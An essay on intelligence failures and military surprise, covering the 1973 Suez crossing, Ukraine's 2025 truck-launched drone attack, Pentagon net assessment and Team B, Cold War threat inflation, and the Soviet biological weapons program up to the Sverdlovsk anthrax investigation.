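DARPA looks for weapons that do not exist yet, which does little to prevent doctrinal surprises that rely on known weapons. Germany's massed tank attack on France in 1940 was such a surprise, and France fell in six weeks. France and Britain had at least as many tanks, but the Germans, as Langan Riekhof and Lin note, combined theirs with radios, which let commanders redirect a division on the move.

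Egypt achieved a similar surprise in October 1973 with anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles that Israel knew it had.

### How the canal crossing worked

In the 1967 war, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground, and Israeli tanks overran Egyptian positions without infantry support. Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula and afterward held the east bank of the Suez Canal. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) lists three lessons that Egypt's planners drew. They had to stop Israeli tanks with weapons that less skilled troops could use, neutralize the Israeli air force, and let Egyptian soldiers fight on the defensive, where they fought well.

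On the afternoon of 6 October, while Syria attacked the Golan Heights, Egyptian infantry crossed the canal in hundreds of small boats. They had no tanks on the far side for about two hours, and only about 100 by nine that evening, so they had to stop Israeli tanks on foot.

Their main long-range weapon was the Sagger, a Soviet missile that its operator steered through a thin wire trailing behind it. It could hit a tank up to about 3,000 meters away, roughly the effective range of Israeli tank guns. It could not hit a tank at very close range, so soldiers also carried the RPG-7, an unguided rocket launcher with a range of a few hundred meters, for tanks that got past the Saggers. The first troops across moved five to ten kilometers inland and waited in ambush. Others fired Saggers from tall earth mounds on the Egyptian bank, which the Israelis had taken for observation posts.

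Egypt had about 60 batteries of SA-2, SA-3 and SA-6 anti-aircraft missiles and more than 2,000 guns behind the canal. Their coverage overlapped from low altitude to above 60,000 feet and reached at least 15 nautical miles into the Sinai. The radars used so many different frequencies that no aircraft could carry enough equipment to jam them all, and Israel had nothing that worked against the SA-6. Most of these defenses had been in place since 1971. Before the war, Egypt moved its SA-6s from airfields some 45 nautical miles west of the canal to within five miles of it.

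The two sets of missiles protected each other. Sagger crews in open desert were easy targets for aircraft and artillery, but the anti-aircraft missiles kept most aircraft away, and Israel had little artillery because it relied on its air force instead. Israeli tanks therefore attacked alone. As long as the Sagger crews stopped them, the tanks could not cross the canal and destroy the anti-aircraft batteries.

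### The losses

The CIA gives two counts of Israel's tank losses in the Sinai. In one, Israel had 293 tanks there and about half were out of action within 36 hours. In the other, it had 250, of which 150 to 160 were out of action within 24 hours. Both counts include tanks that the Israelis later repaired. One brigade went from 50 tanks to 11 by early the next morning. On 8 October two Israeli armored brigades attacked toward the canal and met the heaviest anti-tank missile fire of the war.

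Early accounts exaggerated the effect of anti-tank missiles. In one sample of 119 disabled Israeli tanks, Saggers had definitely destroyed only 8, though they may have destroyed some of the others. The sample left out tanks that the Egyptians had captured or the Israelis had repaired. The CIA concluded that enemy tanks had hit at least 75% of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the war, but that figure covers all 19 days and both fronts, and the Syrians used far fewer anti-tank missiles than the Egyptians. The CIA still thought missiles were the main cause of Israeli tank losses in the first two or three days in the Sinai.

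Israeli aircraft losses on the Egyptian front followed a similar pattern:

| Period | Sorties | Aircraft lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–9 October | 1,897 | 32 | 1.69% |
| Rest of the war | About 6,500 | 19 | 0.29% |
| Whole war | About 8,400 | 51 | 0.61% |

The early losses were high because Israeli aircraft kept attacking the canal bridges, where Egypt had concentrated its defenses. Even so, the worst day's loss rate was 2.86%, below the 3.9% Israel suffered on the first day of the 1967 war, when Egypt had less than a sixth as many anti-aircraft missiles. The defenses succeeded mainly by making the aircraft less effective. Pilots had to stay above 10,000 feet and dodge missiles, so their bombing was inaccurate. They could not circle over the battlefield looking for targets, and the bridges stayed usable.

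Israel lost another 51 aircraft to Syria in about a third as many sorties. The Syrian attack was so close to Israeli towns that the air force had to fly into the defended area to help stop it.

### How Israel adapted

The Israelis changed their tactics within days. One tank in each group watched for missile launches and warned the others. A Sagger took 20 to 30 seconds to reach its maximum range, which often left time to take cover. Crews also fired at the launch point, because a distracted operator could lose control of the missile. The best defense was to send infantry forward with the tanks, a practice the Israelis had neglected after 1967. But their mechanized infantry had not trained properly to fight on foot and suffered more casualties as a result.

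After 8 October the Israelis mostly stopped charging the Egyptian line and let Egyptian tanks come to them. On 14 October the Egyptians advanced and reportedly lost 200 tanks in a day. The following night Israeli troops began crossing the canal westward. They then destroyed many of the anti-aircraft batteries, which gave Israeli aircraft much more freedom to support them.

Asher (2015), a retired Israeli intelligence officer, gives more of the credit to the air force in *On Flexibility / Meir Finkel*. Asher writes that the air force reduced the heat its aircraft gave off and, with help from industry, had cracked the SA-6's guidance system by the end of the war. The CIA may not have known about such work, but it had good evidence that the ground attack made the larger difference. Air support was excellent where Israeli troops had overrun the batteries, but elsewhere the Egyptian defenses were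 still damaging Israeli aircraft in the last three days of the war.

### Drones hidden in trucks

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia with small explosive drones. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The service had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins, which trucks carried close to the bases. The drivers reportedly did not know about the drones. The roofs opened by remote control, and distant operators flew the drones at the parked aircraft. According to Ukrainian accounts, they controlled the drones over Russian mobile phone networks.

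Russia knew small drones well, since both armies were using them in enormous numbers at the front, and Ukraine had been sending larger, long-range drones against bomber bases since 2022. But a drone that can fly only a few kilometers did not look like a threat to a base in Siberia. Defenders who expect aircraft to come from Ukraine also have very little time to react to a drone that takes off from a nearby road.

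Ukraine said its 117 drones had hit 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's cruise missile carriers. American officials estimated that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Analysts using commercial satellite images could identify roughly a dozen destroyed or damaged. The lower figures are more reliable for aircraft destroyed, because burned-out bombers are easy to see from above. Light damage is harder to see, so Ukraine may have hit more aircraft than the images show. Losing even ten would be serious, since Russia no longer builds the Tu-95 or the Tu-22M3, the two main types of bomber hit.

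Twelve days later Israel began an air campaign against Iran, partly with explosive drones that its agents had smuggled in and launched at air defenses and missile launchers from inside the country. Israel must have started preparing long before 1 June, so the two services probably had the idea independently.

### Why counting weapons gives no warning

A count of an adversary's weapons leaves out how its troops will combine them, where they will put them and how well they have trained. Egypt rehearsed all of this in view of Israeli positions. By the end of 1971 the Israelis knew how Egypt planned to cross the Suez Canal and had film of its troops practicing with boats and a pontoon bridge. That December they watched an exercise in which Egyptian engineers cut through a mock sand wall with high-pressure hoses. Israel had built such a wall along the canal, about 50 feet high, and expected it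 to delay the Egyptians for six to eight hours. In 1973 the hoses cut through its looser sections in two or three hours.

Changes in an army's mix of weapons can be a clue to how it plans to fight. Between 1967 and 1973, Egypt and Syria little more than doubled their tanks, from about 1,600 to almost 3,800, while Egypt's stock of anti-aircraft missiles grew more than sixfold. An army that puts so much effort into air defense may be planning to fight under its protection.

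The Israelis had the evidence but did not believe that Egyptian soldiers could carry out such a plan. In *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, Bar (2025), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, calls 1973 a "situational surprise", one from a known threat that seemed improbable at the time. Bar contrasts this with a "fundamental surprise", from a threat nobody had considered. Israeli analysts mistook the troop movements before the attack for an exercise. American intelligence accepted this reading and passed it back to Israel, where it looked like confirmation from a second source.

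Murray (2014) argues in *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* that the way the Arab armies fought was more of a surprise than the timing of their attack. This helps explain why an earlier alarm would have had only a limited effect. The Israeli commander in the Sinai learned on the morning of 6 October that war was coming, but kept most of his tanks back until minutes before it began, partly because he had orders to avoid provocation. With more notice he would have had more tanks near the canal, but he would probably still have sent them forward without infantry.

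Exercises and training are therefore better evidence than inventories of how an adversary will fight. Sagger operators, for example, needed constant practice on a special simulator, so a large order of simulators would have been a useful indicator. Manuals and professional writing can help too. Heinz Guderian, who commanded German tanks in France in 1940, had published a book on massed armor three years earlier. Analysts can also follow the units an army uses to test new tactics. Ukrainian drone units, for instance, posted videos of their experiments online.

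Wargames can reveal a tactic before an adversary has rehearsed it. In Millennium Challenge, an American exercise held in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper played the commander of a Persian Gulf state. In the simulation, he sank 16 American ships with cruise missiles and small boats. The organizers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, which wasted much of the warning.

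None of these indicators would have helped Russia much in 2025. Ukraine said it had planned the truck attack for a year and a half, but a security service can prepare such an operation with few people and no large exercise. Satellites can monitor the test site of a new weapon, such as Russia's nuclear-powered missile, but they cannot pick out one truck with an ordinary-looking load.

### Recovery instead of prediction

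Finkel (2011) argues in *On Flexibility* that trying to predict the next battlefield and the enemy's capabilities generally fails. Finkel, an Israeli colonel who ran the army's doctrine department, wants armies to prepare to recover quickly from surprises. They need a doctrine that allows more than one way of fighting, and a variety of units and weapons, so that some still work when others fail. Commanders need freedom to improvise, and lessons have to spread quickly between units.

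Marcus's (2014) review of *On Flexibility* describes the book's scale for grading how well an army recovers from surprise. At the top of the scale, the army overcomes the surprise and devises a response that puts the enemy in difficulty. Below that, it neutralizes the damage or at least reduces it, and an army that can do neither has failed.

Finkel applies the scale to seven cases. The four successes include Israel in 1973 and Germany's responses to the Soviet T-34 tank and to British chaff. The Germans countered chaff by giving their night fighters guns that fired upward into the bombers' undersides and by building a receiver that homed in on transmitters in the leading British aircraft. Germany still lost the war, despite recovering from both surprises. The failures are France in 1940, Britain's slow response to German armor, and the Soviet army in Afghanistan. These selected cases show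 that armies can recover from surprise, but not how often they do.

The formula for the response margin, M = (F − D) − (A + C), shows why speed of recovery is so important here. If the defender discovers a new use of a weapon only when the adversary attacks with it, the warning time F − D is zero. That leaves:

M = −(A + C)

The margin (M) is always negative, and the defender can only reduce the gap by assessing the problem (A) and fielding a counter (C) faster. The Israelis recognized what was wrong with their tank tactics by 8 October and had better ones within four or five days of the first attack, so M was about −5 days. New equipment took longer, and American TOW anti-tank missiles did not arrive in time for the main fighting, which lasted less than three weeks.

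Recovery also requires surviving the first attack. Israel survived in the Sinai partly because the Egyptians planned to stop and dig in after about ten kilometers, which gave Israeli reserves time to arrive. On the Golan Heights, where the Syrians did not plan to stop, scattered groups of Israeli tanks held out against five or six times their number, and for a day Israel risked losing the war. France did not have time to recover in 1940. Clever tactics also cannot replace a lost bomber that is no longer in production.

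Asher objects that an emphasis on flexibility should not weaken the effort to know the enemy. Bar's examples support this, because they suggest that recovery depends on earlier intelligence work. In 1973 Israel had been studying Egypt and Syria for years, and once the war started it could use sources it had held back. The United States had very few Japanese linguists when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, so it struggled to use the messages it intercepted. Israel likewise knew little about the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that began attacking it and Red Sea shipping in 2023, and took a long time to respond effectively.

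Some defenses against a first blow work without predicting how it will come. In 1967 the Arab states lost about 450 aircraft, most of them on the ground. Within six months Egypt began building hardened shelters for its fighters, and it later added extra runways at every airfield. In 1973 it lost only about 20 aircraft on the ground, and a dozen Israeli attacks never closed an Egyptian airfield for more than a few hours. The Russian bombers attacked by drones in 2025 were parked in the open. Hardened shelters for such large aircraft would have been expensive, but a light roof or netting might have stopped some of the drones.

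## Net assessment and overestimates of Soviet breakthroughs, 1972–1989

By the early 1970s, satellites let the United States count Soviet missile launchers fairly accurately, but the totals did not show which side was gaining an advantage or what either could do about it. In 1973 the Pentagon created an office to study such questions through net assessment, a long-term comparison of two rivals' military strengths, weaknesses and trends. Until then, making such comparisons had been nobody's regular job, because American intelligence agencies wrote estimates of foreign forces and generally left American forces to the Pentagon.

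In the same period, American officials and experts reported several Soviet breakthroughs that later evidence did not support.

### How a net assessment works

The office's first director was Andrew Marshall, an economist by training who had worked since 1949 at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. He set out his approach in April 1972 in a secret paper, *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*. Its basic idea, according to the German translation, *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (RAND, 1972), was that the United States was in a long arms race and should work out what the contest was really about, clarify its own goals, and so become a strong competitor. *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future* (Shishko, 1979) compared the Pentagon to a firm, which has to decide what to produce as well as how to produce it cheaply.

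An assessment starts with a balance, meaning one area of competition, such as the two navies, the armies in central Europe, or American bombers against Soviet air defenses. In the bomber balance, a simple count would list the aircraft, radars and missiles. Marshall also wanted to know how each side's military organizations behaved, because their habits change slowly and can help predict what they will buy. According to Balzer (2024), Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus concluded that the German invasion of 1941 had inclined the Soviets to invest heavily in territorial air defense. Air defense was also a separate and prestigious service in the Soviet Union.

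The analysts then look for asymmetries, differences between the two sides that are likely to last. The Soviet Union had a very long border, and American bombers could choose where to cross it. Next, the analysts project the trends for ten years or more and identify opportunities. In this example, a new low-flying bomber would force the Soviets to replace many of their radars and fighters, using money they could otherwise spend on missiles aimed at the United States. Marshall wanted analysts to diagnose a competition and leave the choice of weapons to the secretary of defense.

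Supporters of the B-1 bomber used this argument in the 1970s, but it is hard to prove. If history and bureaucratic habit already inclined the Soviets to spend heavily on air defense, they might have spent nearly as much without a new American bomber.

Studying each side's habits helps explain earlier mistakes. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) describes how American planners worried about long-range attack while the Soviets at first focused on threats closer to home. Strategic missiles were initially controlled by the Soviet army, which had little interest in intercontinental strikes. An analyst who knew this in 1960 would have had reason to doubt the forecasts behind the missile gap.

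### The Soviet defense burden

Marshall was especially interested in how much of its economy the Soviet Union spent on its military. The published Soviet defense budget was useless for this purpose, so CIA analysts built up their own figure. In simplified form, the calculation was:

b = (Q × P) / Y

Here Q is the quantity of weapons, troops and other military goods, P is their average cost in rubles, Y is national output and b is the defense burden. Satellites gave analysts a fairly good idea of Q. Analysts knew much less about P, because the Soviet government set prices and kept military ones secret.

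In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defense spending from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%, after learning that Soviet weapons cost roughly twice as many rubles as it had assumed. Its estimate of the quantity of Soviet forces hardly changed, so the higher costs meant that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than the CIA had thought.

The Soviet military burden, meaning the share of output spent on the military, mattered for the long-term competition. If military spending grows by 4% a year and the economy by 2%, the military's share of each year's new output is twice the burden. At a burden of 7%, the military takes 14% of the growth, and at 12% it takes 24%, leaving much less for investment and consumers. The United States was then spending about 5% of a much larger economy on its military. On these figures, a long competition favored the United States, which could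 try to make it still more expensive for the Soviet Union.

The new figure showed that Soviet leaders were willing to make large sacrifices for military power, but it was also a sign of weakness. Many commentators took it as evidence of a huge Soviet buildup. In 1983, however, the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2% a year since 1976, about half the rate it had previously estimated, and that purchases of new weapons had hardly grown.

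Marshall thought the burden was considerably higher than the CIA's revised figure, because he believed the Soviet economy was smaller than the agency estimated and that some military costs were hidden in civilian budgets. The economic crisis of the late 1980s suggests he was right about the economy's weakness. Soviet officials later gave widely differing figures for the burden, so nobody has established its true size.

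### Team B

In 1974 the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter published a comparison of past American forecasts with the missiles the Soviets had deployed. After overestimating the Soviet missile force during the missile gap, the agencies had underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build through much of the 1960s.

A board of outside advisers to President Ford proposed that independent experts review the same secret evidence as the CIA. The agency's director, William Colby, resisted the idea, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it in 1976. Three panels reviewed the evidence, one on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, one on air defense against low-flying aircraft, and one on Soviet strategic objectives. The panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

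Pipes and his colleagues accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders, like American leaders generally, believed nobody could win a nuclear war. The group pointed to Soviet military writings on how to fight and win such a war, the Soviet civil defense program, and the steady growth of Soviet forces. They inferred that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and might use a nuclear advantage to intimidate the West or even to fight. The rival explanation was that Soviet generals planned for war because that was their job, while the political leaders mainly wanted to deter an attack and avoid falling behind.

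Some of the panel's reasoning about particular weapons was much weaker. The Soviets had spent years trying to detect American submarines without relying on sound, but American intelligence had found no working system. Team B called this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one secretly. The simpler explanation was that the research had not succeeded, and no such system ever came to light. The panel also expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that many.

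Team B stated in its report that its members were chosen because they took a more somber view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. No panel in the exercise argued for a milder view, and the Senate Intelligence Committee criticized this imbalance in 1978.

Team B's defenders have a serious case. Pipes argued in *Commentary* in 1986 that the panel had done its assigned job of testing assumptions that the CIA had stopped questioning. He was right that Soviet military thinking differed from American thinking. After the Cold War, Polish and East German archives revealed plans for the early use of many nuclear weapons in a European war. The Soviets also secretly broke arms control treaties, most seriously with their biological weapons program.

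The evidence supports Pipes's account of Soviet generals' plans better than his account of political leaders' aims. In the early 1990s, researchers working for Marshall's office interviewed former Soviet officers, officials and weapons designers. They found that the leaders understood how destructive a nuclear war would be and feared it. The arms industry also pushed many weapons into production for its own reasons, so the size of the arsenal was a poor guide to strategy.

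A CIA review in 1989 found that the agencies' estimates from 1974 to 1986 regularly exaggerated how fast the Soviets would modernize their long-range nuclear forces. Team B was therefore wrong to think that the agencies were still underestimating these forces, though it may have been partly responsible for the later errors. After the panel on missile accuracy argued that Soviet missiles were more accurate than the CIA believed, the official estimates of their accuracy rose. In 1985 the CIA concluded that the SS-19, one of the main Soviet missiles, was much less accurate than the agency had thought.

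### The suspected particle-beam weapon

In the 1970s, American satellites photographed a guarded research site near Semipalatinsk, the Soviet nuclear testing area in Kazakhstan. It had a large building with very thick walls, and workers there were assembling steel spheres about 18 meters across. The CIA called it Unidentified Research and Development Facility 3.

Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, believed that the Soviets were developing a particle-beam weapon there. It would fire a stream of protons or electrons at nearly the speed of light to destroy incoming missiles. Keegan thought the spheres were meant to contain small nuclear explosions that would supply the vast energy needed for each pulse. He also cited Soviet papers on related physics and reported traces of hydrogen from the site. Scientific advisers who reviewed the evidence were not persuaded. Keegan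 retired in 1977, and that May *Aviation Week*, a trade magazine, presented the claim as a coming Soviet breakthrough. President Carter and his defense secretary, the physicist Harold Brown, denied that a breakthrough was near.

There were good physical reasons for doubt. The Earth's magnetic field bends the path of a charged particle into a curve of radius:

r = p / (qB)

Here p is the particle's momentum, q its charge and B the strength of the field. For a proton with an energy of one billion electron volts in a typical field of 50 microteslas, r is about 113 km. A beam fired above the atmosphere at a missile several hundred kilometers away would curve back well before reaching it. More energetic particles would bend less but would require a larger accelerator, and the operators would still have to correct for variations in the field. Within the atmosphere, collisions with air would scatter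 the beam and reduce its energy. ARPA began studying such weapons in 1958 under the name Seesaw and gave up in 1972.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American scientists visited the area and learned that the site was for nuclear rocket research. In a nuclear rocket, a reactor heats hydrogen, which expands and rushes out of a nozzle. This explains the hydrogen, the shielding and the need for large gas vessels. The United States had tested engines of the same kind in Nevada until the early 1970s, so in this case analysts would have done better to look for a Soviet copy of an American program than for something exotic.

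The Pentagon made similar claims about lasers in the 1980s. Its booklet *Soviet Military Power* suggested that lasers at the Sary Shagan test range, also in Kazakhstan, might damage American satellites. In July 1989 the Soviets let American scientists and members of Congress inspect one of the suspected facilities. The visitors found kilowatt-power lasers, far too weak for an anti-satellite weapon.

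### Yellow rain

Starting in the mid-1970s, refugees from Laos, mostly members of the Hmong minority, described aircraft releasing a yellow substance over their villages. Many reported vomiting, bleeding and deaths. The Hmong had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War, and the communist government of Laos, a Soviet ally, was attacking them. Similar reports came from Cambodia and Afghanistan.

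In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. A laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons made by certain molds, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. The following March the US government accused the Soviet Union of supplying the poisons and its allies of using them, and blamed the attacks for more than 10,000 deaths in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. If the accusation was true, the Soviets had violated the treaty banning biological and toxin weapons.

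The yellow spots turned out to be full of pollen. American officials suggested that the attackers had added it so that victims would inhale the poison more easily. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the government on chemical and biological weapons, and the bee expert Thomas Seeley argued that the spots were bee feces. The pollen came from plants that bees visit in the region, and it had lost its protein, as pollen does when a bee digests it. Wild honeybees in Southeast Asia leave their nests in large swarms to defecate. In 1984 the two scientists went to Thailand with a Thai colleague and were caught in a shower of yellow droplets from bees too high to see easily. Chinese scientists had already traced a similar yellow rain to bees in the 1970s.

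Very few laboratories reported positive results for trichothecenes, and government laboratories in the United States and Britain could not confirm those results in their own samples. Molds produce these toxins naturally, so a trace would not prove an attack. An American team that interviewed refugees again in Thailand found that some earlier witnesses had been repeating what others had told them.

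Bee droppings explain the yellow spots very well, but they do not explain every refugee's illness. Those who still think there were attacks point to Laotian pilots who said they had fired chemical rockets. In 2007 Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer argued that the medical reports, testimony and flight records, taken together, favored some kind of chemical or toxin attack. Troops may have used another chemical, such as a riot-control agent. The specific claim that they used Soviet mold poisons is much less likely, since nobody has found a weapon filled with them in more than four decades. The US government has never formally withdrawn that claim.

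### How missing evidence became a threat

Threat inflation means presenting an adversary's capability as larger or nearer than the evidence supports. Sincere analysts can do this by treating a failure to find a weapon as a sign that the adversary has hidden it, as Team B did in its argument about submarines.

Probability theory shows what is wrong with this. Let p be the chance, before a search, that a secret weapon exists, and f the chance that the search would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the chance becomes:

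p′ = p(1 − f) / (1 − pf)

Suppose the probability that the Soviets have a new weapon is 20%. A search with a 50% chance of finding the weapon if it exists lowers the probability to about 11% if it finds nothing. If the Soviets hide the weapon so well that the search has no chance of finding it, the probability stays at 20%. An analyst may reasonably argue that secrecy makes a failed search very weak evidence against the weapon, but not that it is evidence for the weapon, because a failed search never raises the probability.

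Analysts can also protect a theory by adding to it. When scientists found pollen in yellow rain, supporters of the poison theory claimed that the pollen served a military purpose. Each addition must also be true, so the explanation becomes less likely even as it accounts for more facts. The theory that yellow rain was bee feces explained the pollen without any addition, and it correctly predicted that the pollen would be digested.

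Secrecy made the mistakes harder to correct. Few people had seen the photographs of the Semipalatinsk site, so outside scientists could test the claim only against general physics. The yellow rain claim was easier to check because refugees and journalists had samples, and biologists could observe the bees in the field.

Some of the organizations that raised the alarms also stood to gain from them. The Air Force had the same stake in a large Soviet threat as it had during the missile gap. Pipes and Paul Nitze, an adviser to Team B, joined the Committee on the Present Danger, founded in November 1976 to campaign for higher military spending. The Reagan administration cited yellow rain while asking Congress to pay for new chemical weapons, and its missile defense program later funded research on particle beams.

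These interests do not prove that anyone exaggerated on purpose, and officials who had negotiated arms control treaties with Moscow had reason to play down Soviet cheating. An interest in the outcome is a good reason to look for independent evidence, such as tests by a second laboratory or a visit to the site. The alarms also did not cause the American buildup alone, since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the real growth of Soviet missile forces had a large effect too.

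Net assessment offers some protection against overestimates, because it requires analysts to look for an adversary's weaknesses as well as its strengths. But it depends on the same intelligence as other estimates, so an assessment based on an inflated estimate of the Soviet missile force would have been wrong even if analysts had compared both sides carefully.

### The office since the Cold War

Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment until January 2015, when he was 93. The Department of Defense's historical list *Key Officials* (2026) gives his starting date as 16 November 1973, so he served for more than 41 years. James Baker succeeded him in May 2015.

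Most of the office's reports are secret, so outsiders know its record largely from people who worked there. One of them, Krepinevich, credits it in *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* with anticipating China's military challenge decades in advance and foreseeing how precision weapons would change warfare. Marshall helped develop such ideas in the 1980s as chairman of a working group for the government's Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy, which published *Discriminate Deterrence* (1988). After the Cold War, Krepinevich wrote one of the office's best-known assessments, on the revolution in precision weapons, drawing partly on Soviet military writings. The forecasts he cites were good, but he has a stake in the office's reputation, and outsiders cannot count the forecasts that failed.

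On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment to close. In a memo, he reassigned its employees and canceled its contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million a year. Hegseth also wanted a plan for a replacement. The Dupuy Institute's *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025), a note from one of the office's former contractors, gives the deadline for that plan as 30 days. The Pentagon's spokesman described this as rebuilding the office to match the department's priorities (Lubin 2025).

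Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, had complained for years that the office wasted money and produced too few real net assessments. He focused on its contracts with Stefan Halper, an academic who had also been an FBI informant in the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025) mentions other critics who thought the office had neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The office's defenders included Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Rush Doshi, a China specialist quoted in The Blaze's *Hegseth razing Pentagon's future-focused think tank*.

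RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that closing the office would turn the Pentagon's attention to short-term problems and make it more likely to misjudge China. It also argues that the closure had a political motive, noting that a Pentagon social media account accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax" the day after the order. Grassley's complaints about the office's contracts could still be valid, but stricter controls would have addressed them without closing the office.

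Hegseth later restored the office in a reduced form. The encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment* says the office has a smaller budget, citing a *Washington Post* report of 24 October 2025 whose headline said Hegseth had restored and downgraded it. In August 2026 the Department of Defense still listed the director's post as disestablished. Both accounts could be correct if the restored office has a lower-ranking head. Marshall had advised the secretary of defense directly, and a more junior official would probably find it harder to get an unwelcome assessment to the secretary.

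## The Soviet biological weapons program and its defectors, 1972–1992

American officials underestimated the Soviet biological weapons program while they were reporting Soviet beam weapons and mold poisons that nobody could confirm. In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Over the next few years the Soviet government built the largest biological weapons program in history. Western governments suspected a violation by 1980 but did not learn the program's size until a senior scientist defected in October 1989.

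The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. According to slides from the University of Maryland (2013), the original British draft included verification and a ban on weapons research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both.

### How Biopreparat worked

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, but by the late 1960s some of its own officers thought the program so unproductive that they considered ending it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military program, did most to save it. Ovchinnikov argued that genetic engineering would make better weapons, and Smirnov supported him. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on interviews with former weapons scientists, several of whom thought Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons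 and wanted power and money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West. He supposedly said that the party would pay for one weapon but not for ten medicines.

The Politburo created Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974. It presented itself as a civilian organization that made vaccines and other medicines, while a secret directorate of the General Staff directed the weapons program. The University of Maryland slides list five main sites: four research institutes and a production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Biopreparat also had about 40 smaller facilities, including plants that could switch to weapons production in wartime. Estimates of its total staff run as high as 30,000 to 40,000. The Defense Ministry kept three institutes of its own, at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and the Agriculture Ministry ran a program against livestock and crops.

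Biopreparat had two cover stories. Local people were told that its institutes did civilian research, and about 15% of the work was civilian. People who knew the work was military were told that it was defensive, which the convention allows. Only employees with a special clearance officially knew that they were making weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had this clearance. Many others must have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

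These arrangements made the program very hard to detect. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but the equipment inside was dual-use. The KGB controlled each institute's documents and communications. A spy recruited at random from Vector's staff would have had less than a 1% chance of holding the special clearance, and might have reported in good faith that the institute worked on vaccines.

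### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, died of anthrax. The first Western report appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) includes a declassified CIA report from the same month. The CIA already suspected that the city had a biological weapons installation, but found too little evidence to connect it with the deaths. Its analysts also thought it would be surprising for the Soviets to work with a germ for which they had no effective vaccine or antidote.

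After more detailed newspaper reports appeared early in 1980, analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military base in the city, and of a visit by the defense minister. Until then, nobody had recognized the importance of this evidence.

In March 1980 the Soviet government said that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. This was plausible because anthrax was common among animals in the region. It also seemed to fit the timing of the cases better than an airborne release did. A cloud of spores passes quickly, and textbooks gave an incubation period of five to seven days, so the cases should have stopped soon after a release. But people kept falling ill for about six weeks, which could be explained if they had stored contaminated meat in refrigerators and eaten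 it later.

Studies from the 1950s had indicated that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to cause symptoms, so the later cases did not need a second cause. Both sides overlooked these studies when they tried to explain the delay. American analysts supposed that some people had inhaled spores and others had then eaten meat from contaminated cattle.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, the biologist who later challenged the yellow rain claims, to review the evidence on the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. He saw no sign of intestinal anthrax, which the American explanation required, and began to doubt the sources for that explanation, which were mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. But a lack of intestinal cases was an even bigger problem for the Soviet explanation. Meselson also learned that an American physicist had been living in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and had noticed nothing unusual.

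In April 1988 Soviet scientists presented autopsy data at meetings that Meselson had arranged in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Meselson called their explanation, that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax, and told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence supported it. The CIA was unconvinced, in part because Soviet officials had explained the high number of male victims by saying that the head of the household always got the largest portion of meat.

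In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, an interview he gave at 94, Meselson says he had only reported what the Soviets told him and had no strong belief either way, but his Senate testimony went further. The American claim was true, though the yellow rain affair had given him good reason to distrust American claims about Soviet biological weapons.

### Mapping the victims against the wind

Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, became Russia's president in 1991. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that an accident at a military biological weapons site had caused the deaths. Meselson finally took a team to the city that June and returned in August 1993. Local pathologists had kept autopsy slides, which showed damage between the lungs characteristic of inhaled anthrax.

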